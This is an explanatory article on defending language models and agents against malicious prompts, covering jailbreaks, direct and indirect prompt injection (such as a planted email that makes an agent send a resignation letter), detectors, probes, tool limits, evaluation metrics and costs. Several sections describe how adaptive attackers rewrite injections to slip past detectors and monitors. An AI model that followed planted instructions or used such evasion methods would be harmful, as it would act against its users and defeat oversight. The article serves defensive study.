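# Defences against malicious prompts: trade-offs among accuracy, cost and ease of updating

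## Malicious prompts and where a defence can act

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a likely next piece and adding it. The text it is given is called the prompt. Companies build these models into chat assistants, search tools and agents, which let the model take actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. A malicious prompt is any input meant to make a model act against its developer's rules or its user's wishes. Developers defend against such prompts with text filters, trained detectors, retrained models and limits on what an agent may do. Every one of these defences has drawbacks: some attacks get through, some legitimate work gets blocked, the defence takes computing time, and someone has to change it when attackers find a way round it.

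### Kinds of malicious prompt

Suppose a school runs a homework assistant whose developer has forbidden it to write finished essays. A pupil who types "write my essay on Macbeth" is making a plain harmful request, though it is harmful only by the school's standards. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such openly harmful requests as usually straightforward to detect. If the pupil instead asks for a scene in which an actor reads a complete Macbeth essay aloud, the request becomes a jailbreak, a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. The pupil could also spread the request over several turns of conversation, each innocent on its own.

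Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, a translation app's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might be to translate whatever the user enters. An attacker enters an instruction to write a limerick instead, and the model writes one. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the system but places the text where the model will later read it. David C's 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

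Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and people still use the term loosely. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as an injection if it impersonates a more trusted speaker. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has an even wider definition, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Two success rates for "prompt injection" may therefore describe quite different attacks.

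### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

Web developers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so that the database can never interpret that text as a command.

An application built on a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents into one string and splits it into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that calculation marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a full cure like the one for SQL injection, and that designers should treat the model as "inherently confusable"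 and limit the damage.

Developers use role tags to mark stretches of the string as system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning or tool output (text that comes back from a web page, a mailbox or another program), and they train the model to give some roles more authority than others. To test how well models keep track of these roles, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to recover the tag from the model's internal numerical states. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied them to text written in the style of one role and tagged as another. The classifiers mostly identified the role that the style suggested, so they usually classified text that sounded like a user as a user message, even inside a tool-output tag.

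Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have other causes, but the team also reworded one kind of injected text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. Role tags seem to work as one clue among several, and an attacker controls most of the others.

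The problem was still open in mid-2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel makes the same diagnosis and adds that a successful injection now triggers actions, where it once produced only a bad answer. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks for the third year running, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the difference to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. This explanation is plausible but difficult to check. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. For now, the case for strong defences rests more on what attacks achieve in tests than on recorded harm.

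### A planted email and the points where a defence can act

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such test, an attack on the company's own browser agent. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instruction, and resigns on the user's behalf.

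The same attack could target a simple email assistant used by someone named Maria, whose mailbox contains the planted email. She asks for an out-of-office reply, and the application fetches her recent messages to find the dates, then joins them to the system prompt and her request. The model processes the whole string and writes a tool call, a structured line that names a tool (here one that sends email) and gives the recipient and the text. Ordinary software then runs the call. Finally, the model writes Maria a short note saying it has finished.

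Before the model reads a fetched email, the application can pass it through a detector, meaning any component that labels a text malicious or benign. The detector may be a keyword rule, a classifier trained on past attacks, or a judge, which is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text is malicious. The application can also let the email through but mark it as data. Spotlighting, for example, puts delimiters around outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside them. A defence at this point acts before anything has gone wrong, but it has little evidence beyond the wording, and legitimate emails can also be full of instructions.

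**Inside the model.** An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal states while the model processes the email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) used one called TaskTracker, which compares the states before and after the outside text comes in and flags drift away from the user's task. The operator needs access to those states, which a company renting a closed model over the internet normally doesn't have.

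Before Maria's email arrives, the developer can **train the model** on examples of injected instructions so that it tends to ignore them. OpenAI did this after its automated search found a new class of attacks, and shipped the retrained model to every user of the browser.

**At its tool calls.** Suppose the model has followed the planted text and written the call that would send the resignation, but the call has not yet run. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model checks the agent's step before the tool runs. The application could also ask Maria to confirm, and she would presumably notice. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler measure, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. Drafting a reply requires permission to read mail but not to send it, so the model would have no access to the sending tool when it read the planted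 email. David C passes on a similar rule of thumb, that a model processing a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges.

Limits on tools don't depend on anyone recognising the injection. However, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that such limits require a clear account of what the agent is supposed to do. An instruction such as "deal with my inbox" hardly provides one. Limits can also help the attacker. According to Poireault, Fogel described attacks that a list of approved commands made easier because it already included the commands the attacker wanted.

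A detector can read **the model's output** before it reaches anyone. This works well for the homework assistant, because a finished essay is recognisable however the pupil asked for it. For Maria, checking the closing note is too late if the letter has already gone out. Records of the model's output and tool calls are still somewhat useful, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed ones appear in them.

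### The basic measures

Most detectors give each text a score, and flag the text if the score is above a set threshold. A malicious text that the detector flags is a true positive; a benign text that it flags is a false positive. Two rates follow:

- false positive rate = benign texts flagged ÷ all benign texts
- miss rate = malicious texts let through ÷ all malicious texts

Suppose the detector in front of Maria's assistant examines 200 ordinary emails and 100 planted ones, and flags 10 of the ordinary and 90 of the planted. Its false positive rate is 5% and its miss rate is 10%. With a higher threshold, it might flag only 2 ordinary emails and 70 planted ones, for rates of 1% and 30%. The detector is no better or worse than before, so either rate alone is little use for judging it. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to keep false positives below 5% on test data before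 they let anyone attack.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim against the whole defended system. Some papers, that of Hassan and colleagues among them, use the same name for the miss rate, which is a different quantity. With a detector in front of the model and no other barrier, the two are related like this:

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed attacks that the model carries out

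If 10 of 100 planted emails get past the detector and the model acts on 3 of them, the miss rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 3%. Measuring the detector and the model separately and multiplying the two rates can give the wrong success rate, as the *LLMail-Inject* results show. In that public contest, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to plant an email in a simulated assistant's mailbox. An attempt succeeded only if the application retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it and the model called the sending tool with the right arguments. Emails that the detectors caught had triggered the tool substantially more often than emails that slipped past, apparently because disguising an attack makes it less effective. Multiplying separate measurements would therefore have overstated the attackers' success.

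Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system still completes. An assistant that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero, but its utility for Maria is also zero.

### AgentDojo

Many published results come from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a bank; and a travel agency. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The suite pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, so banking, with 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, has 144 pairs. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs across the four settings. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) used in its evaluation, has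 949 pairs, and the increase is entirely in the workspace setting.

In each test, the attacker's text appears where text from outsiders normally would, such as in the body of an email. After the run, fixed functions check the state of the simulated world, for example whether money moved or an email was sent. The tests don't use a language model as the scorer, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the scorer.

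AgentDojo measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection. The original definition of utility under attack also requires that the attack cause no side effects, but the description in *SecOPD* does not. Under that description, an agent that drafted Maria's reply and also resigned for her could count towards both utility under attack and targeted attack success.

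In 2024, a trained injection detector reduced attack success to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that utility dropped significantly. The scores are now dated, but they show why attack success and utility should be considered together.

A more serious weakness is that most later evaluations, according to Ma and colleagues, run only the fixed attack texts supplied with the suite, although its designers meant others to add new attacks. A low attack success rate on the fixed texts is weak evidence that a defence will stop an adaptive attacker, who can try again and change the attack in response to the defence. A detector called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one agent, but 28% succeeded after Ma's team had a language model rewrite the injections, guided only by which ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, who allowed their attacker far more computing power, raised the attack success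 rate against spotlighting from about 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to more than 95%.

### Three properties and a claimed choice

Accuracy is how well a defence stops attacks while leaving legitimate use alone. Cost is the computation, delay and money involved in running and maintaining the defence. Ease of updating is how quickly, cheaply and safely its operators can change it to stop a new attack.

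Hassan and colleagues claim that current defences often force designers to choose among accuracy, low cost and ease of updating, which they call performance, efficiency and adaptability. They argue that customers cannot adapt third-party moderation services to new attacks because those services are closed, and that large models used as judges can be accurate but are expensive to run and retrain. They propose their own detector, built from small classifiers, to avoid this trade-off.

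The claim is more a premise of their paper than a result. They base it on work from 2023 and 2024, and it concerns detectors, which have to recognise an attack to stop it. A rule that withholds the sending tool while Maria's assistant reads strangers' mail costs almost nothing to run and needs no update when attackers change their wording. However, it makes the assistant less useful when Maria wants it to answer one of those strangers.

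## What a detection score says about accuracy

The detector in front of Maria's assistant flagged 90 of 100 planted attack emails and 10 of 200 ordinary ones, so 90 of its 100 alerts were correct. But a third of the emails in that test were attacks, a far larger share than a real mailbox would contain. If one email in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would raise more than 50 false alarms for every attack it caught. Only some of the scores that researchers publish would show this problem.

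### The common scores

Papers on detectors typically report some of the following:

- recall = malicious texts flagged ÷ all malicious texts (which is 1 − miss rate)
- precision = malicious texts flagged ÷ all texts flagged
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Unlike plain accuracy, which is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly, F1 doesn't count the benign texts that the detector correctly lets through.

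Unlike these scores, AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, does not require a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means every malicious text scores above every benign text, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

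The table shows one detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, on two collections of texts.

| Score | Half of the texts malicious | One text in 1,000 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| AUC | unchanged | unchanged |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Plain accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

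Adding more benign texts of the same kind changes neither recall, which is measured only on malicious texts, nor the false positive rate, which is measured only on benign ones. Balanced accuracy and AUC combine these two rates, so they don't change either. Precision and F1 use counts from both groups and fall as attacks become rarer. Plain accuracy rises here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score even higher on the second collection, at 99.9%.

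### When attacks are rare

Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90 of the malicious ones, a recall of 90%. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign prompts, so only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100 benign prompts, and precision rises to about 47%. Raising recall to 100% while keeping the 1% false positive rate would increase precision only to about 9%.

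In general, if *p* is the malicious share of the traffic:

precision = *p* × recall ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

The same arithmetic applies to any rare threat. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a deepfake defence that lets 99.9% of benign cases through has a precision of 47.4% if one case in 1,000 is an attack.

The precision of real detectors also falls sharply when injections are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They calculated that its precision would be 89% with nine benign prompts per injection and 7% with 999.

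Operators rarely know how common attacks are, so *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) calculates precision for attack shares from 1% to 10%. The detectors it tests read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session and classify the agent as hijacked or not. At a 2% attack share, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one.

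That figure also depended on the kind of benign session. Precision was 11.7% with only ordinary benign sessions and 3.9% with only the difficult ones included in the test set to provoke false alarms. So the false positive rate and AUC depend on the kind of benign texts in a test, though not on how many there are.

Researchers disagree about whether AUC causes the confusion. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can deceive readers when one class is rare, and they recommend plotting precision against recall. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the curve as a description of the classifier that does not depend on class balance. In its example, the same point on the curve corresponds to a precision of 0.87 when there are nine negative cases for each positive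 one, and 0.39 when there are 99. The two positions seem compatible, because AUC describes how well a detector ranks texts, while an operator also has to know the threshold and roughly how common attacks are.

The ​threshold can matter a lot, even when AUCs are similar. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to review an agent's actions, with two different models on recorded AgentDojo runs. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.930 and 0.934. But under the monitor's own decision rule, one version flagged 17.3% of benign runs and the other 3.8%. If 2% of runs were attacks, their precisions would be 9.6% and 32%.

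AUC also gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose. Shire and Kim compared two detectors and found that the one with the slightly higher overall AUC did worse at false positive rates below 10%.

For these reasons, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, fixed the false positive rate at 0.1% and compared recall. Their detector caught 65.3% of injections, against 9.4% for PromptGuard, an earlier detector from Meta. Among the 100,000 prompts above, their detector would catch 65 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. This comparison is much more useful than two F1 scores. But they had trained their detector on another part of the same benchmark, which probably helped it.

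An operator can also raise precision without changing the detector by checking only traffic where attacks are more common. Jacob and colleagues point out that ordinary chat contains almost no injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves. A model provider that screens everything therefore needs a lower false positive rate than a company that screens only the emails its assistant fetches.

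How much a false alarm matters depends on how the system responds to it. If the system blocks the prompt, a 1% false positive rate means refusing 999 legitimate requests in the example. If the assistant only asks Maria to confirm before it sends money, she would probably tolerate the interruption.

### The F1 of a detector that flags everything

Rare attacks depress F1, and common attacks can inflate it. A detector that flags every text has a recall of 1, and its precision equals *p*, the malicious share of the test set. Substituting these values into the formula for F1 gives:

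F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 ÷ (*p* + 1) = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

If half the test set is malicious, this useless detector scores 0.67. If *p* is 0.8, it scores 1.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.89.

Suppose a second detector catches 80% of attacks and flags only 1% of benign texts. On the test set with 80% malicious texts, its F1 is 0.888, slightly below the 0.889 of the detector that flags everything. Their balanced accuracies are much further apart, at 0.895 and 0.5. AUC would also distinguish them, because a detector that gives every text the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

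*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier's scores carry no information, flagging everything maximises F1. It also shows that, when scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. That threshold therefore never exceeds 0.5, however harmful false alarms are to the operator. Choosing a threshold by F1 is convenient, but it assumes a weight for false alarms that the operator may not agree with.

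Test sets in this field normally contain many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' records and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. At 86%, a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 score of about 0.93. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the malicious share and the false positive rate.

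### Texts from an unfamiliar source

The calculations so far assume that the detector's recall and false positive rate are the same in deployment as in testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested that assumption for activation probes, which are detectors that read a language model's internal states. The test used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract secrets, and benign text such as business emails.

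In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the datasets together and divides them into five parts. They train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. Each time, the training and test data share no prompts, but both include prompts from every dataset. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on the one left out.

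A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. The gap was 8.4 percentage points on that model, 8.0 on Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 on two smaller Qwen models. Differences between models were much larger on some individual datasets than on average. In one unfamiliar dataset of injections into tool output, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

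The most worrying result for an assistant like Maria's comes from the Enron corpus, a collection of real business emails that are all benign. A probe whose training data included some of these emails had a false positive rate of 0.8% on others from the corpus. When Fomin left the whole corpus out of training, the rate was 17.4%. At that rate, if one email in 1,000 were an attack and recall were still 90%, only about one alert in 200 would be real.

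A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Five of the datasets contain only benign prompts and six contain only malicious ones, so a probe that recognises the formatting of an Enron email can classify it correctly from that alone. To test whether this was possible, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset from the model's internal states. It was right 89.1% of the time on the raw states and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses those states as many mostly inactive features. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right less than 6% of the time.

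Fomin then examined the 50 most influential features in the probe that used the autoencoder. For 28% of them, leaving out a single dataset at least halved the feature's weight in the probe. On Gemma the figure was 44%. This suggests that the probes rely partly on clues that hold only for particular datasets.

This doesn't prove that those clues cause the gap. When Fomin removed the suspect features from the Llama probe, its AUC on unfamiliar datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap also wasn't limited to single-label datasets. On five datasets that mix benign and malicious prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

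Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training the probe against an opponent trained to identify the dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and deleting suspect features. The best raised performance on unfamiliar datasets by only 0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions in the internal states that best identified the dataset lowered that performance by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. So the information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why it is hard to remove one and keep the other. Fomin did not search exhaustively for good settings, and a better remedy may exist.

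Abbasi and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem when they trained five kinds of detector on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent records, and tested them on AgentDojo runs. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. One detector, which reads the full text of each step, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, and it scored 0.996 on AgentDojo when they trained it on AgentDojo runs.

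The wording of the two benchmarks explains much of this. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's benign training records and 5% of its attacked ones, so it strongly predicted the label despite having no connection to hijacking. In AgentDojo, a rule that searched for five fixed phrases from the suite's attack texts had an AUC of 0.998.

AlignmentCheck, which Abbasi's team did not train on either benchmark, scored about 0.93 on AgentDojo, so the task is not impossible. That score may be inflated, however, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo.

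Leave-one-dataset-out testing is clearly better than ordinary cross-validation, and for simple probes it takes only minutes per dataset. But it still gives only an estimate, and the true loss of accuracy could be larger if the available datasets resemble one another more than they resemble real traffic.

### Attacks that a detector misses with confidence

If a detector gave uncertain scores on unfamiliar text, a person could check the doubtful cases. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in a standard dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text.

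All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, missing between 1% and 14%. But they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions that were placed inside a document and changed the model's output without adding anything harmful.

Biswas then measured how confidently the detectors classified the attacks they missed as safe. If a detector's score is its estimated probability that a text is an attack, its confidence that the text is safe is 1 minus the score. For the missed attacks, this confidence averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of text with enough misses to measure.

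As Biswas acknowledges, part of that result follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.004 the confidence could not have been lower than 0.996. The stronger evidence is that missed attacks had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, two to thirty times lower than the threshold. Sending borderline cases to a person would therefore have caught few of them.

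Standard checks on scores can fail to detect this. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that a fifth of the texts that score 0.2 are attacks, for example. Calibration error is the average mismatch. The larger Prompt Guard, tested on documents containing scams or misinformation, had an error of 0.062 over all texts but 0.907 over the attacks alone.

The low figure is less reassuring than it looks because the test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents. A detector that gave every text a score of zero would have had an error of only 0.072. The high figure measures how far the attacks' scores fall below 1, which is not calibration in the usual sense. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would do badly on it if some attacks looked just like ordinary text. Still, the two figures together establish that an operator shouldn't read a low score from this detector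 as a low probability of attack.

A detector can miss attacks because its threshold is badly placed or because its scores don't separate attacks from benign inputs. On the document instructions that all three detectors handled badly, ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42, worse than chance. It still missed 99% of the attacks after Biswas chose a new threshold using benign documents of the same kind, so it would need different training. A language model acting as a judge missed 80.5% at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, so a lower threshold would catch more attacks.

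The attacks that detectors missed were also dangerous. Biswas ran the injections against two small language models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard, the injections each detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught.

### Attackers who adapt

Fomin and Biswas mostly measured distribution shift, in which the texts differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to the detector. By contrast, an adaptive attacker chooses texts because the detector misses them. Fomin says that a small gap in leave-one-dataset-out testing would not show that a detector can withstand such an attacker.

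Repetition alone greatly increases an attacker's chance of success. If a detector misses 10% of attacks and each attempt is independent, at least one of 22 attempts will get through with a probability of 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. An attacker who learns from the failures should need fewer attempts.

Weak clues in the training data make it easier for a detector to learn. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one superficial property of the text that the attacker controls, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They measured only the detector's scores, not whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent.

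In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including special prompts, retrained models, detectors and hidden checks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero rates for the majority. Against the four detectors, the success rate was above 90% for three and 71% for the fourth. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a public contest. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

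These percentages measure how often attackers succeeded after long searches with feedback, so they don't give the chance that a single message will work. When the automated attack targeted detectors, it also received their confidence scores, which an outsider attacking a private system might not see. Still, the results show that the collapse of spotlighting was not exceptional.

A stricter threshold would not easily solve the problem. Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user, so a detector that caught them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. When attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate adds many false alarms for each extra attack caught.

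### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

A defender can argue that a detector is worth having even if a skilled attacker can get past it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing detectors as easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks. They say they did not aim to measure how hard each defence is to break, and an attack's final success rate doesn't show how much effort it took. Their results therefore neither support nor refute the defender's argument.

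Biswas provides some evidence that injections rewritten to evade a detector are less effective on the model behind it. A language model rewrote 91 injections, and for each detector Biswas kept the version of each injection with the lowest score. The miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard rose from 59% to 99%, and that of ProtectAI's detector from 65% to 87%. But while 38.5% of the original injections worked on the model, only 15% of the versions that Prompt Guard scored lowest did, and 20% of those that ProtectAI's detector scored lowest. The *LLMail-Inject* contest provided similar evidence.

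The loss was apparently large enough that an attacker would have done better sending the original injections. About 15% of the rewritten injections both evaded Prompt Guard and worked, and about 17% did so against ProtectAI's detector. In Biswas's larger set of 210 unmodified injections, which had the same categories and target model, the figures were 23% and 29%.

That is encouraging for defenders, but the rewriting method was crude. It made only four versions of each injection and chose among them by the detector's score alone. An attacker can instead test the versions and keep only those that both evade the detector and still work, which is closer to what Nasr's team did. Biswas therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

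The amount of effort an attack takes also matters. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for a claim of security but too strict for deciding whether a detector is worth installing. Needing a day on a cluster would deter someone who wants a free essay from the homework assistant, but not someone who wants to empty a company's bank account.

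An attacker may also be able to spread the cost over many victims. Suppose the search for a working attack costs $2,000, the attack works on 15% of the mailboxes it reaches, and each success is worth $50. The attacker gains an average of $7.50 per mailbox and breaks even after 267 of them. Reaching 10,000 mailboxes would bring in $75,000, far more than the search cost, but if the operator recognises the attack and blocks it after 100, the attacker earns only $750 and loses $1,250 overall.

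## What a defence costs

Installing a detector has drawbacks for both the operator and their users. Papers often report a single figure for "overhead" or "utility", which can combine several of the following drawbacks.

| Cost | Unit | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Arithmetic operations per token, or dollars per million tokens | The operator |
| Delay | Seconds added to each response | The user who is waiting |
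| Wrongly refused requests | Refusals per 1,000 legitimate requests | The refused user, and any staff who review alerts |
| Lost or damaged work | Share of legitimate tasks that come out incomplete or wrong | The user, and anyone who relies on the result |

A defence can do well on one measure and badly on another. A keyword rule takes almost no computation but may refuse many legitimate requests. Worse answers are the easiest problem to miss, because the user sees no error message.

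### Estimating computation

A model's parameters are the numbers that its training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, so a model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives this estimate with a correction for long texts:

operations per token ≈ 2*N* + 2 × layers × context length × width

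The context length is the number of tokens the model can take as input, and the width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The correction is fairly small when the context length is less than about 12 times the width.

*N* leaves out the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers, because the model looks up only one row of it per token. Leaving it out greatly lowers the estimate for small detectors. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M* page, the first version of Meta's detector has 86 million parameters in its main network and another 192 million in its embedding table. The detector needs about 172 million operations per token, and counting the table would more than triple that estimate.

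*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) calculates the compute needed to use Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, as a judge. The model uses 3.57 billion parameters on each text token and, with a 3% correction, needs 7.36 billion operations per token, about 43 times as many as the classifier. On a 500-token email, the classifier would perform 86 billion operations and the judge 3.7 trillion.

A judge usually processes more than the email. Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page describes an OpenAI model that classifies text according to a written policy. The model has 21 billion parameters but uses 3.6 billion of them on each token, so it needs about 7.2 billion operations per token. If it reads a 500-token policy with the 500-token email and writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it processes 1,300 tokens and performs about 109 times as many operations as the classifier.

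Prices differ much less. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page lists the newer version of Meta's classifier at $0.04 per million tokens. *LLM-as-Jev* reports that another provider, Fireworks, charges $0.10 for models below 4 billion parameters and $0.20 for somewhat larger ones, and notes that such pricing makes small models more expensive per operation. Screening 100,000 emails of 500 tokens each would cost $2 with the classifier and $5 or $10 with a small judge that writes no reasoning. Few companies would choose between them on price. The total can still be large for a provider that screens everything. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

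### When a check adds delay

Delay depends on more than the number of operations. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the time to write a token as the time processors spend communicating plus the longer of the arithmetic time and the time to read the parameters from memory. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, occupies 8 gigabytes. If the memory supplies 2,000 gigabytes a second, reading the parameters takes 4 milliseconds per token, so 300 tokens of reasoning take at least 1.2 seconds. A classifier avoids this wait because it processes the whole email in one pass and writes nothing. Dividing a judge among more processors can speed it up, but generally raises the cost per token.

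Prompt Guard 2 accepts only 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel, so long documents needn't add much delay.

A check can also run in parallel with the protected model instead of before it. The user then waits only for whatever part of the check is left when the model is ready to answer or act, rather than for the whole check. Suppose Maria's assistant takes two seconds to read an email and write its next tool call. A half-second check in parallel adds no delay, and a three-second check adds one second.

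This works only if the application holds back the model's answer and tool calls until the check finishes. OpenAI's software kit for building agents runs input checks in parallel by default, and according to its documentation, the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a check raises an alarm. By then, the agent could have sent the planted resignation letter. OpenAI therefore recommends in its developer guide that the check run first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

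Checks that change the text are also poorly suited to running in parallel. If a filter deletes a suspicious sentence while the model is reading the email, the model may already have read the original. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that this kind of timing problem can cause errors, and recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on one another.

An operator can also release the answer before the check has finished. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI sometimes does this with its own reasoning judge and can still intervene if the judge finds something unsafe. Intervening at that point can cut short a long conversation with the homework assistant, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

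### Requests that a defence wrongly refuses

If staff spent two minutes reviewing each of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, the reviews would take about 33 hours and could easily cost more than the computation.

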